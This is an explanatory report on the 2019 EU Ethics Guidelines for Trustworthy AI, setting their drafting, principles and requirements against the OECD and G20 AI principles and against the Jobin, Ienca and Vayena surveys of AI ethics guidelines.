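# The EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI among the AI principles of 2019: the OECD, the G20 and the comparative studies

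## What are the EU guidelines, and what else was being published in 2019?

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the "EU guidelines") are a non-binding document on how organisations should develop and use artificial intelligence. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG), chaired by Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia. The group published the guidelines on 8 April 2019. About six weeks later the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its own AI principles, and in June the G20 ministers followed with a set drawn from the OECD's.

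The Commission, the EU's executive, wanted the guidelines as part of an AI strategy it had announced in April 2018. It asked the HLEG for two documents. The ethics guidelines would advise the people who build and deploy AI systems. The Policy and Investment Recommendations would advise the EU institutions and member states, including on whether to write new laws.

Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives a friendly account of its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). By her figures, the members came from 28 countries and 44% of them were women. They included academics in ethics, law and computer science, as well as people from companies, consumer organisations and trade unions. One member was Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines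 published*. The group met nine times before it finished, and its rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could write a dissenting opinion, but none did. The agreement was weaker than this suggests, because members agreed to the EU guidelines as a whole and, according to the document's first page, do not necessarily agree with every statement in them.

### From three components to a list of questions

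The HLEG calls an AI system trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful means that it complies with existing law. It must also be ethical because laws can lag behind technology or fit it badly, and robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a system can do harm even when its makers mean well. Each component is necessary but not sufficient. *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (Gasparotti and Hoffmann, 2019), a brief for the German think tank cep, points out that the guidelines offer advice only on ethics and robustness. The guidelines tell developers to obey the law but don't explain how.

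The first chapter derives four ethical principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and from human rights law more broadly:

- Respect for human autonomy: people keep control over their own lives and oversight over AI, and systems do not unjustifiably deceive or manipulate them.
- Prevention of harm: AI should not injure people or otherwise leave them worse off.
- Fairness: society shares the benefits and costs of AI justly, developers avoid unfair bias, and people can challenge decisions that AI has made about them.
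- Explicability: organisations disclose what a system is for and explain its decisions as far as they can, with more effort where a wrong decision would do more damage.

The principles can conflict. Face recognition, for example, may reduce crime and so prevent harm, but it limits privacy and so autonomy. The HLEG gives no formula for resolving such conflicts and calls instead for reasoned, evidence-based reflection. It does hold that some rights, such as human dignity, must not be balanced against other interests, and that developers should not go ahead with a system in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

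The second chapter turns the principles into seven key requirements. The explanations here follow *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper (COM(2019) 168) that the European Commission issued on the same day as the guidelines.

1. Human agency and oversight. Systems should help people make better-informed choices, and humans must be able to supervise them. Supervision can mean stepping into every single decision, monitoring the system as it runs, or holding the power to decide when to use it at all. The less oversight is possible, the more testing a system needs.
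2. Technical robustness and safety. Systems should withstand attacks and errors, give accurate and reproducible results, and have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance. People should have full control over their own data. Developers should also check the quality of data before they train on it, and control who has access.
4. Transparency. Developers should log how a system reached its decisions and explain them to the people concerned. Users should know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
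5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Developers should tackle bias in data and code from the start, make systems accessible to people with disabilities, and consult those whom a system may affect.
6. Societal and environmental well-being. Developers should consider the effects on the environment, on other sentient beings, on future generations and on democracy.
7. Accountability. Someone must answer for a system's results, auditors must be able to examine it, and people whom it harms unjustly must have a way to get redress.

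The third chapter is the assessment list, which restates each requirement as questions for a development team. The accountability requirement, for example, is based on the principle of fairness, which includes the idea that a wronged person can get a remedy. A remedy is possible only if somebody is responsible and somebody can reconstruct what happened, so the requirement covers auditability, reporting of negative effects, and redress. In the preliminary version of the list, which appeared in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), a team had to ask who is accountable if things go wrong and whether those people have the skills to take on the responsibility. It also had to ask whether employees or outsiders can report risks and biases, whether they have a single contact point for doing so, and whether an external auditor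 will look at the system.

A team that works through these questions will probably find gaps, which is useful, but the questions have no pass mark. Gasparotti and Hoffmann judged the guidelines "too general and vague to be implemented directly". For example, the HLEG asks for a level of safety in proportion to the risk but names no standard, which in their view encourages companies to play down a risk and then meet a minimum they set themselves. Smuha writes that HLEG members were also reluctant to release the list before anyone had tried it, so they proposed a pilot phase. According to the European Commission's web page for the guidelines, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and the group presented a final list, known as ALTAI, in July 2020.

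### What changed after the December draft

The HLEG had published a first version on 18 December 2018 (the "December draft") and asked for comments. The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), the web page for that version, gives 1 February 2019 as the closing date. The Commission counted responses from 511 organisations, companies, research institutes and individuals. The most visible change afterwards is that ten requirements became seven:

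| December draft | Final text |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Non-discrimination; design for all | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
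| Accountability | Accountability |

So this was mostly a merger. Eight of the old requirements pair off into four, two keep their names, and one is new.

The principles changed more. The December draft had five: beneficence ("do good"), non-maleficence ("do no harm"), autonomy, justice and explicability. The HLEG took them from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who was also a member of the group. AI4People had collected the principles in six earlier documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, and sorted them under four headings borrowed from medical ethics. It then added explicability as a fifth. The EU guidelines therefore began as a summary of earlier lists, and in the December draft the group wrote that it "believes in the benefits of convergence". This matters for later studies that count how often such documents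 agree, because some of that agreement comes from copying.

The final text drops beneficence as a principle. Smuha names it among the most controversial points in the group and adds that members often did not divide along industry and civil society lines, but she does not report the arguments. The December draft had put sustainability and the UN's development goals under beneficence, and care for the environment and animals under non-maleficence. Both are now under the new requirement of societal and environmental well-being, so readers who compare only the lists of principles will miss that this content was kept.

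Lawfulness became a separate component because many commenters objected that the December draft confused ethics with law. That draft had two components, technical robustness and an "ethical purpose" that combined fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles. Some commenters suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to fend off binding rules. The HLEG set up a small legal task force to review the text, and it split the "ethical purpose" component in two. Inside Privacy (2019), a law firm's blog, lists the addition of lawfulness among the key changes. The change was smaller than this suggests, because the December draft already assumed that developers comply with all applicable regulation, but the revised text no longer presented that legal duty as an ethical choice.

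The group's longest dispute was about the distant future. In the December draft, the group raised the possibility of conscious machines, artificial moral agents and a general AI that improves itself, and said it could not agree on how much of a concern these were. Members argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting, Smuha writes, and respondents to the consultation were just as divided.

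### Soft law, and why so many bodies wrote it

Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning written norms meant to guide conduct but that nobody can enforce in court. The EU guidelines are weak even for soft law, because an expert group has no power to make rules and the Commission was free to ignore the result, as it is with the reports of its roughly 700 other expert groups. The Commission chose to back the seven key requirements and encourage companies to apply them. In the December draft, the expert group had promised a mechanism for organisations to sign up formally, but in the final version companies may simply use the guidelines if they wish.

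The HLEG was one of many groups working on AI ethics. According to the European Commission, international discussion of the subject began to grow in 2016, when Japan put it on the G7 agenda. By the end of 2018, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the UK, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai had AI ethics initiatives under way, as did companies, universities and campaign groups.

There were several motives for publishing AI principles. AI had moved into everyday products, and reports of harm kept coming. Governments were writing national AI strategies and wanted an ethics chapter. They were also competing. Smuha describes a "race for ethical leadership", and the Commission openly hoped that a reputation for trustworthy AI would give European companies an edge. Soft law suited these aims because it is quick to produce. The HLEG needed nine months from its first meeting to its final text, whereas the EU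 AI Act, the binding law that came later, took more than three years from proposal to adoption. The commenters raised a less flattering explanation, that principles require little of a company and may delay regulation. The HLEG's own record fits that explanation poorly, since in its second report, in June 2019, the group asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability and audits for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives.

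With so many bodies publishing principles, it was hard to know which list to follow. The Commission responded with a single European text that, in Smuha's account, would build on the existing ones and "rise above" them. The HLEG likewise insisted that it was not writing yet another list of principles, although it did write one and attached an assessment list to it.

The main events fell within little more than six months:

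- 18 December 2018: the HLEG publishes the December draft.
- 1 February 2019: the consultation closes.
- 8 April 2019: the HLEG publishes the final text, and the Commission issues COM(2019) 168.
- 17 May 2019: the foreign ministers of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, agree to examine whether a legal framework for AI is feasible, as Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, notes.
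- 22 May 2019: the OECD adopts its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence.
- 8 and 9 June 2019: the G20's trade and digital ministers meet in Tsukuba, Japan, and annex AI principles to their statement.
- 26 June 2019: the pilot phase begins, and the HLEG publishes its Policy and Investment Recommendations.
- 28 and 29 June 2019: the G20 leaders meet in Osaka.

### Reaching beyond the EU

The HLEG wrote for Europe but hoped for a wider audience. In both the December draft and the final text, it set itself the aim of fostering discussion of "an ethical framework for AI at global level". The December draft also referred to "Trustworthy AI made in Europe". The HLEG revised this after commenters objected that systems made elsewhere can also harm people in Europe, and decided that its framework should cover every AI system used there, whatever its origin. Smuha compares this to the EU's data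 protection law, which also binds foreign companies. Basing the framework on human rights also helped to widen its reach, because most countries have at least formally committed to them.

The European Commission stated its ambitions more directly in COM(2019) 168, writing that the EU could take "a leadership role in developing international AI guidelines", perhaps with a shared method of assessment. It planned to start with countries it considered like-minded, naming Japan, Canada and Singapore, to see how far their draft guidelines could converge with the European ones, and then open a broader discussion. It would also invite non-EU companies and international organisations into the pilot phase, take part in work on technical standards, and argue its case in the G7 and the G20. The document mentions the OECD only in a footnote, as one of the hosts of events where the EU might conduct public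 diplomacy, though the OECD was six weeks from adopting the first intergovernmental AI principles.

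## How are the OECD and G20 principles related to the EU guidelines?

The G20 AI Principles copy the OECD's almost word for word. The OECD Principles and the EU guidelines are less closely related. Separate expert groups wrote them in parallel over most of a year, and the two documents have similar headings but very different amounts of detail.

### Two groups at work at the same time

The OECD spent about as long preparing its principles as the HLEG spent on the EU guidelines. In May 2018, a month after the Commission announced its AI strategy, the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy decided to set up an expert group, later known as AIGO. According to the background notes in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), AIGO met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February.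 The committee developed a draft Recommendation from the group's final document and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The OECD Council, where the member governments sit, adopted it on 22 May.

These dates limit who could have copied from whom. The HLEG published the December draft between AIGO's second and third meetings, so AIGO's members could read it and use it in their two remaining meetings. The final EU guidelines came out more than three weeks after the OECD committee had approved its own draft, so the changes the HLEG made between December and April, such as merging ten requirements into seven, cannot have reached AIGO through a published text. AIGO could also have influenced the HLEG, which was still revising when AIGO finished its work, but the dates don't show whether influence occurred in either direction.

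The HLEG's ideas could also have reached the OECD through people before they were published. The OECD's list of AIGO members includes two Commission officials, Irina Orssich and Jean-Yves Roger. Since the Commission also coordinated the HLEG, they may well have known how its text was developing. UNESCO and the IEEE, an engineers' association, also had people on AIGO and wrote AI guidelines of their own. Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, reads this as a sign that the OECD worked closely with these bodies to align its principles with theirs. That is plausible, but membership of AIGO shows only that they had a chance to influence its work. The OECD's account of the drafting does not mention the December draft, and the preamble to the Recommendation refers only in general terms to work in other international forums.

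The two groups had very different members. Gasparotti sorted them by their official biographies:

| Background | HLEG | AIGO |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 0% | 46% |
| Industry | 42% | 15% |
| Universities | 26% | 14% |
| Research organisations | 16% | 18% |
| Civil society | 16% | 7% |

AIGO's chair, Wonki Min, was a Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee that would receive the group's work. The United States had three officials in the group and Russia had two delegates, while China had no delegation. Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI each had someone there too. So officials drafted much of a text that their own governments would have to sign, whereas the HLEG wrote advice that no government had to accept. The OECD's text is shorter and more general, as one would expect given this difference.

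### What 42 countries signed

Section 1 of the Recommendation contains the five OECD Principles. The OECD addresses them to all "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals who play an active role in an AI system's life, from design to operation. In the 2019 version they were:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by extending human abilities, reducing inequality and protecting nature.
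- Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and should build in safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", which roughly means that a person can make the decision.
- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, understand its results, and be able to challenge results that harm them.
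- Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should keep track of data and decisions so that others can examine them later, and should manage risks continuously.
- Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles.

The five recommendations in Section 2 are addressed to governments, which should invest in AI research and open datasets, foster the digital infrastructure that AI needs, and adapt their regulation, for instance by letting companies test systems in a controlled environment. Governments should also prepare workers for change and support those who lose their jobs, and cooperate internationally on matters such as technical standards. The EU guidelines have no counterpart to this section because the HLEG gave its advice to governments in a separate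 report in June 2019.

According to an OECD press release (2019), the organisation's 36 members at the time signed the OECD's AI principles, together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) pointed out that the signatories included the United States but not China. Some EU states, including Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, did not sign either.

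An OECD Recommendation is soft law, like the EU guidelines, but it has more political weight. The OECD describes its Recommendations as a political commitment and expects adhering countries to do their best to carry them out, whereas no government had signed the EU guidelines. The committee also had to report on implementation within five years. In the press release, the OECD cited its earlier privacy guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, as evidence that such texts can shape binding law. It also said that the Commission backed the new Principles and that the Commission's expert group had produced guidelines, but it did not explain how the two texts were related.

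### The G20 copy

On 9 June 2019 the trade and digital ministers of the G20 (2019) committed to a "human-centered approach to AI", guided by principles that they attached in an annex to their statement. They described them as non-binding and drawn from the OECD Recommendation. The annex repeats the five OECD Principles in full, with American spelling, and then the five recommendations. The ministers left out the OECD's definitions, including that of an AI system, and its arrangements for reporting on progress.

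They also treated the two sections differently. In the annex's opening sentence, the G20 (2019) "supports" the principles in Section 1 but only "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2, which in diplomatic usage means neither approving nor disapproving of them. So the G20 governments endorsed general principles for everyone who works with AI, but did not endorse the advice on their own research budgets, labour policies and regulation. Gasparotti's description of the annex as "a complete endorsement of the OECD's recommendation" is therefore true only of Section 1.

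The G20 brought in six countries that had not signed the OECD text: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. China mattered most, since it and the United States were the two leading countries in AI. It now supported the same sentence as the United States and the EU, that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". But China did not adhere to the Recommendation itself, so the OECD's expectations of adherents did not apply to it. China's support gave the principles a reach that the EU guidelines lacked, but it also suggests that the wording commits governments to rather little. States that differ so much over democracy could probably agree on this sentence only because they did not have to specify what democratic values require of an AI system. Gasparotti, despite his "complete endorsement", writes that consensus is "a long way off".

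This was a mixed result for the Commission. It had hoped to lead the development of international guidelines, but the G20 took the OECD's text instead. However, the EU is a member of the G20, and most of its member states had already signed the OECD version in May.

### How much do the texts differ?

Gasparotti wrote his comparison in July 2019 to find out whether the G20's choice had made the EU guidelines less relevant. He set passages from the seven key requirements next to the OECD Principles they resemble:

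| OECD Principle (2019) | Key requirements that Gasparotti matches to it |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Human agency and oversight; privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability; technical robustness and safety |
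| Transparency and explainability | Transparency; human agency and oversight; accountability |
| Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety; transparency; accountability; human agency and oversight |
| Accountability | Accountability; human agency and oversight |

Every requirement has at least one match, and Gasparotti concludes that there is "no major difference" between the two texts. But the matches are loose, because the headings are so broad that almost any sensible requirement would fit under one of them. Human agency and oversight appears under four of the five principles, as does accountability. The table is good evidence that the two groups had the same concerns, but not that they expect developers to do the same things.

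Gasparotti's institute, the Centre for European Policy (cep), also had a position to defend. In the same paper, he argues that the EU should not make its guidelines binding, because this would further disadvantage European companies against American and Chinese ones. A finding that everyone has already agreed on much the same voluntary principles suits that argument. The comparison is still accurate for the headings, and Gasparotti grants that the EU guidelines are clearer and more detailed. He suggests that the OECD could use the HLEG's questionnaire as a template for its practical guidance.

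Applying the two texts to a case shows how they differ. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to turn down a loan application. Under the EU guidelines, people should be able to demand "a suitable explanation" of how a system reaches its decisions whenever it has a significant impact on their lives, and a refused loan would probably count. The bank should answer promptly and in terms a layperson can follow. It should also be able to explain how far the system shaped its decision and why it uses the system. The HLEG accepts, however, that developers may have to trade explainability against accuracy.

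Under the 2019 OECD wording, the bank should give the applicant "meaningful information" that lets her understand the outcome. Since the decision went against her, she should also receive plain information about the factors and the logic behind it, so that she can challenge it. The OECD doesn't require the decision to be significant, so a customer who was refused a small discount could expect the same. But the information only has to be "consistent with the state of art", so the bank has an excuse if nobody yet knows how to explain its model. The OECD also says nothing about the bank's reasons for using the system.

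The EU guidelines are stricter than the OECD principles on some points but not all. They entitle the applicant to a fuller explanation, while the OECD principles let more people ask for one and tie it directly to the right to challenge a decision. The EU guidelines cover remedies separately, under accountability.

Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and visiting professor of cyberspace law, was much more critical of the OECD text. Clarke (2019) had already consolidated a large set of AI principles into a list of 50, under ten themes. Four days after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, he published a line-by-line assessment of the five principles against this list. He gave a point for each item that matched a passage in the text, even weakly or partially. The OECD Principles scored 20 out of 50. The EU guidelines had scored 37, the only respectable result up to then.

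The 30 items that Clarke could not find in the OECD text include avoiding the deception of humans, consulting stakeholders about design, ensuring the quality of data, and auditing safeguards. The EU guidelines cover all four. He also criticised some of the passages to which he gave points. For example, "capacity for human determination" earned a point for human review of decisions. But a capacity for review does not mean that anyone carries one out, the OECD offers it only as an example, and the reference to the state of the art again provides an excuse.

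Length explains part of the gap. The EU guidelines run to 38 pages and the five OECD Principles to about one, so the HLEG had far more room to cover the items on Clarke's list. Clarke also gave every item the same weight, and he built the list from earlier documents, which favours a text that compiles what others have written, as the HLEG did when it started. The scores therefore reflect fairly well how much guidance each text contains, but they are a poor measure of how far the two groups disagreed. They are compatible with Gasparotti's finding, since he compared the headings and Clarke counted the items under them.

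Clarke explains the difference by arguing that the OECD treats social needs as a constraint on economic development and that the United States has always had a strong influence on its negotiations. The preamble offers some support for this, since it refers to preserving "economic incentives to innovate" and to making trustworthiness a competitive advantage. But the Commission also hoped that trustworthiness would give European companies a competitive advantage, so an economic motive alone can't explain the difference.

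The OECD also avoided the word "ethics", which the HLEG put in the title of its guidelines. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024), a post on its AI website, explains that ethics vary between cultures and that terms such as fairness and transparency are more specific. This may be true of transparency, but people disagree about fairness at least as much as about ethics.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

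The OECD has since revised its text twice. In November 2023 it updated its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers systems that generate content. In May 2024 it revised the principles themselves, and several of the changes brought them closer to the EU guidelines:

| OECD text of 2019 | OECD text of 2024 | Related passage in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
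| "Capacity for human determination" | "Capacity for human agency and oversight" | The requirement of human agency and oversight |
| No provision on overriding a system | People can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways | The ability to override a system's decision, under human agency and oversight |
| "Protecting natural environments" | The same, with "environmental sustainability" as an explicit aim | The requirement of societal and environmental well-being |
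| Privacy in the text of the second principle | Privacy in its heading as well | The requirement of privacy and data governance |

The record does not establish that the OECD borrowed the phrase "human agency and oversight" from the EU guidelines, although it is the exact name of an EU requirement. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) explained each change. It linked human agency and oversight to the risk that people misuse AI systems or use them for purposes their makers did not intend. The provision on overriding systems came out of the debate about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the AI safety summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. For environmental sustainability, the OECD's reason was that the topic had become more important. The OECD cited an EU text only for the privacy heading, and that text was the proposed AI Act, cited alongside the priorities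 of OECD and G7 members. The report's discussion of the five principles does not mention the HLEG. By 2024 the phrase "human agency and oversight" was five years old, and the OECD could have picked it up in many places.

The new wording also changed less than the table suggests. Human agency and oversight is still only an example of a safeguard, and the state of the art still limits what AI actors have to do, so Clarke's objections of 2019 still apply to the revised sentence. On explainability, the OECD now wants everyone affected by a system, not only those harmed by a decision, to get plain information about its data and logic, but it added the words "where feasible and useful". The texts moved apart on the tracing of data and decisions, which the OECD transferred from robustness to accountability and the HLEG lists under transparency.

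The G20's annex still has the 2019 wording, so the OECD and G20 texts no longer match. China and India, for example, have supported the older principles but have not endorsed the provision on overriding dangerous systems.

The number of adherents has grown slowly. By December 2023 there were 46 countries, and by May 2024 the OECD counted 47 jurisdictions, including the EU. Saudi Arabia, which had supported the principles only through the G20, joined in June 2025. The Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) reported ten adherents from outside the OECD, which makes 48 with the 38 members. The OECD's undated overview page gives 47, probably because it is older.

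## What did Jobin, Ienca and Vayena find, and where do the EU guidelines stand in it?

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), health ethics researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, compared 84 documents that list principles for AI. They released the study as a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence*, and a journal published it in September 2019 as *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*. They found that five principles each appear in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (doing no harm), responsibility, and privacy, though the documents differ widely on what these principles mean and how to apply them. The EU guidelines are among the 84 documents, but the OECD Principles are not.

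### How the researchers found and coded the documents

The study is a scoping review, which means that the researchers tried to find every document of a certain kind and mapped the contents without judging their quality. No database of AI guidelines existed, so they searched in four steps:

1. Link collections. They went through four web pages that collect links to AI principles. These led to 68 documents, of which 27 were eligible and not duplicates.
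2. Google. They searched for six English phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", after logging out and deleting their cookies so that their own history would affect the results less. For each phrase they followed the first 30 results, including articles that merely mentioned AI principles, and found 13 more documents. Results 31 to 200 added another 15.
3. Citation chaining. They read the documents they had for references to others, which added 17.
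4. Monitoring. While they were already analysing the texts, they kept watching for new ones until 23 April 2019 and added 12.

A document was eligible if an institution had issued it in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, if its title or description referred to AI or something closely related, and if it expressed a moral preference for some course of action. These broad criteria let in Google's AI principles, but also a discussion paper on India's national AI strategy and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a research report on how attackers might exploit the technology.

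Next, one researcher labelled passages in all the texts by theme, a step called coding. This produced 3,457 codes, 1,180 of which concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then used the ethics literature to help group these codes into 13 categories, and merged two of the categories into others, which left 11. Both researchers checked the grouping, but the first round of labelling seems to rest on one person's reading.

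### The eleven principles

The preprint gives these counts:

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share | Examples of what counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | Explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | Bias, discrimination, diversity, accessibility, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | Safety, security, harm, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | Accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
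| Privacy | 47 | 56% | Personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | Benefits, well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | Consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in every document, and even transparency is missing from eleven. The researchers counted safety under non-maleficence, together with security and the prevention of harm, so the table doesn't show how many documents mention safety.

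The ranking depends partly on how broad the categories are. Justice and fairness covers more than fifteen terms, so a document counts towards it even if it asks only for accessible design or only for a right to challenge decisions. Trust and dignity cover one term each. The number five is also a little arbitrary, since Jobin and colleagues speak of convergence when more than half of the documents mention a principle, and beneficence fell two documents short.

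Jobin, Ienca and Vayena suggest why transparency comes first. Some philosophers see it less as an ethical principle than as a condition for fulfilling others, since nobody can contest a biased decision without knowing how it was made. People with different priorities could therefore all ask for transparency. For the gap between non-maleficence and beneficence, the researchers point to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones. A simpler explanation is that people write guidelines mainly to restrain, and companies hardly need guidelines to want their products to be useful.

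### Where the EU guidelines fit

The HLEG published the final EU guidelines 15 days before the monitoring ended, so they were probably among the last 12 additions. The OECD adopted its Principles a month after the monitoring ended and the G20 followed in June, so the study can't show that the EU guidelines agree with either text.

Nor do the footnotes settle which themes the researchers found in the EU guidelines. They cite the guidelines under eight of the eleven, leaving out responsibility, privacy and beneficence. But accountability and privacy are both in the names of key requirements, so the footnotes must be examples and not a full record of the coding. Comparing the study's terms with the text of the seven requirements gives a better idea:

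| Key requirement | Closest themes in the study |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Freedom and autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Non-maleficence |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy; justice and fairness (quality of data) |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Justice and fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability; beneficence; solidarity |
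| Accountability | Responsibility; justice and fairness (redress); transparency (audits) |

The EU guidelines also touch on the remaining two of the eleven themes, dignity and trust. The HLEG covers dignity in its chapter on fundamental rights, and trust is in the guidelines' title.

The EU guidelines are therefore typical on the five common principles and unusual on the rare ones. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena count six documents that mention solidarity, and their passage on it cites six. The EU guidelines are among those cited because they ask for respect for vulnerable groups. The other five come from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (which advises the Commission), the South Korean government, a Finnish ministry, a global trade union federation and a group called Women Leading in AI. But a long text has more room for rare themes than a company's web page, so the guidelines'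 breadth is weak evidence of how much the HLEG cared about each theme.

Human oversight is half of the first EU requirement, but it has no theme of its own in the count. The researchers mention it only as a means to other ends, such as transparency or preventing harm. The count would also have missed the HLEG's removal of beneficence as a principle, because any passage about well-being still counts as beneficence.

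The EU guidelines differ most from the rest of the corpus in their emphasis on trust. The EU, OECD and G20 texts are all organised around trustworthy AI, but only 28 of the 84 documents mention trust. Of those 28, one by a French commission on research ethics warns against trusting AI too much, and a few others argue that trust in AI could weaken public scrutiny of the companies that make it. The HLEG can answer that it wants systems to deserve trust, which is different from wanting people to trust them.

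### What the documents disagree about

Jobin and colleagues give their second finding as much weight as the counts. They describe disagreement about what a principle means, why it matters, which issues and actors it applies to, and how to put it into practice.

Transparency, the most common principle, shows all four differences. Some issuers want developers to publish source code, while others want them to disclose how they use data, what a system's limitations are, or how much money goes into AI. Most see transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but some value it for legal reasons or because it builds trust, and a few connect it with democracy. Some apply it to automated decisions and others to conversations between people and machines. To achieve it, data protection offices and non-profit organisations tend to propose audits, whereas companies tend to propose technical solutions.

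This last difference probably reflects interests as well as expertise, because a technical solution leaves the company in charge while an audit can bring in an outsider. Similarly, the researchers found that companies wrote about discrimination much less than about fairness and bias, and tended to focus on their customers when they wrote about the benefits of AI. Others wanted AI to benefit humanity or, in the case of the Montréal Declaration, a list of principles from the city's university, "all sentient creatures".

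The documents that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena count as supporting the principle of responsibility rarely define the term, and often leave unclear who should bear it. Different documents assign it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Sage, a British software company, even suggested holding AI itself accountable in a human-like way, while several other organisations insisted that only humans can be responsible.

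The principles can also conflict. One of the researchers' examples is that reducing bias may require larger and more diverse datasets, while respecting privacy and autonomy means giving people more control over their data. Suppose a company trains software to recognise skin cancer, and most of its photographs show light skin. The software will probably make more mistakes on dark skin, so fairness is a reason to collect more photographs of dark-skinned patients. The company also needs to record skin colour to check whether the problem has gone away. But some patients will refuse to share their photographs, and if dark-skinned patients refuse more often, perhaps because doctors have treated them badly before, respecting their choice will preserve the bias.

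One organisation might then use the photographs without asking again, and another might delay the product until enough patients agree. Both could have published principles that name fairness and privacy, and the study would have recorded agreement on both principles. The EU guidelines call for reasoned reflection on such conflicts, though they don't resolve this one either. Many of the documents offer less, according to Jobin and colleagues. They found it unclear how to rank the principles, how to resolve conflicts between them and who should enforce them.

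### The 2020 follow-up

Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, repeated the exercise for the Council of Europe, where a committee was considering a legal framework for AI. They combined four existing collections, including the 2019 corpus, and searched the websites of 45 leading AI companies. Their search ended on 1 March 2020 with 116 documents.

The results hardly changed. Transparency stayed at 87%. Privacy rose most, from 56% to 64%, while justice and fairness rose from 81% to 84% and non-maleficence from 71% to 72%. Responsibility fell from 71% to 68%. Beneficence reached half, 58 of 116, and again narrowly missed the top group.

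This is not independent confirmation, because two of the three original researchers did the work, using the same eleven categories and some of the same documents. However, the pattern held even though the sample changed considerably. Ienca and Vayena left out intergovernmental and supranational issuers, which had produced eight of the original 84 documents. At most 76 can have carried over, so at least 40 of the 116 were new.

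Because the follow-up leaves out international bodies, it excludes the EU guidelines, the OECD Principles and the G20 AI Principles, so it can't show how well these three agree. It does show that the popularity of the five principles doesn't depend on those bodies, because the principles appear just as often in documents from companies, national governments, universities and campaign groups alone.

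In the follow-up, only 62 of the 116 documents, a little over half, explicitly call for respecting or promoting human rights. The EU, OECD and G20 texts all do, which makes them more like each other than like the average document. The share was 58% among documents from Council of Europe members and 50% among the others, a gap of only about five documents.

Ienca and Vayena also compared regions with an automated word search and found more emphasis on trust and solidarity in documents from Council of Europe countries. A document counted if it contained a single matching word, so this is weak evidence of what its authors considered important.

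### Whose documents are they?

Of the 84 documents in the 2019 study, 20 came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, together about 40%. Japan had four, and Germany, France and Finland had three each. No document came from China, and none came from an African or South American country acting on its own.

Jobin and colleagues counted 19 documents from the European Union, just behind the United States. Science Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019), a news report on the published article, gives the same figures. The 19 exclude British documents, although the United Kingdom was still a member state in April 2019. Including them would have given the EU 33 documents and a clear lead. The researchers attribute six of the 19 to EU institutions, but three of those came from the Greens, the AI4People project and the Council of Europe.

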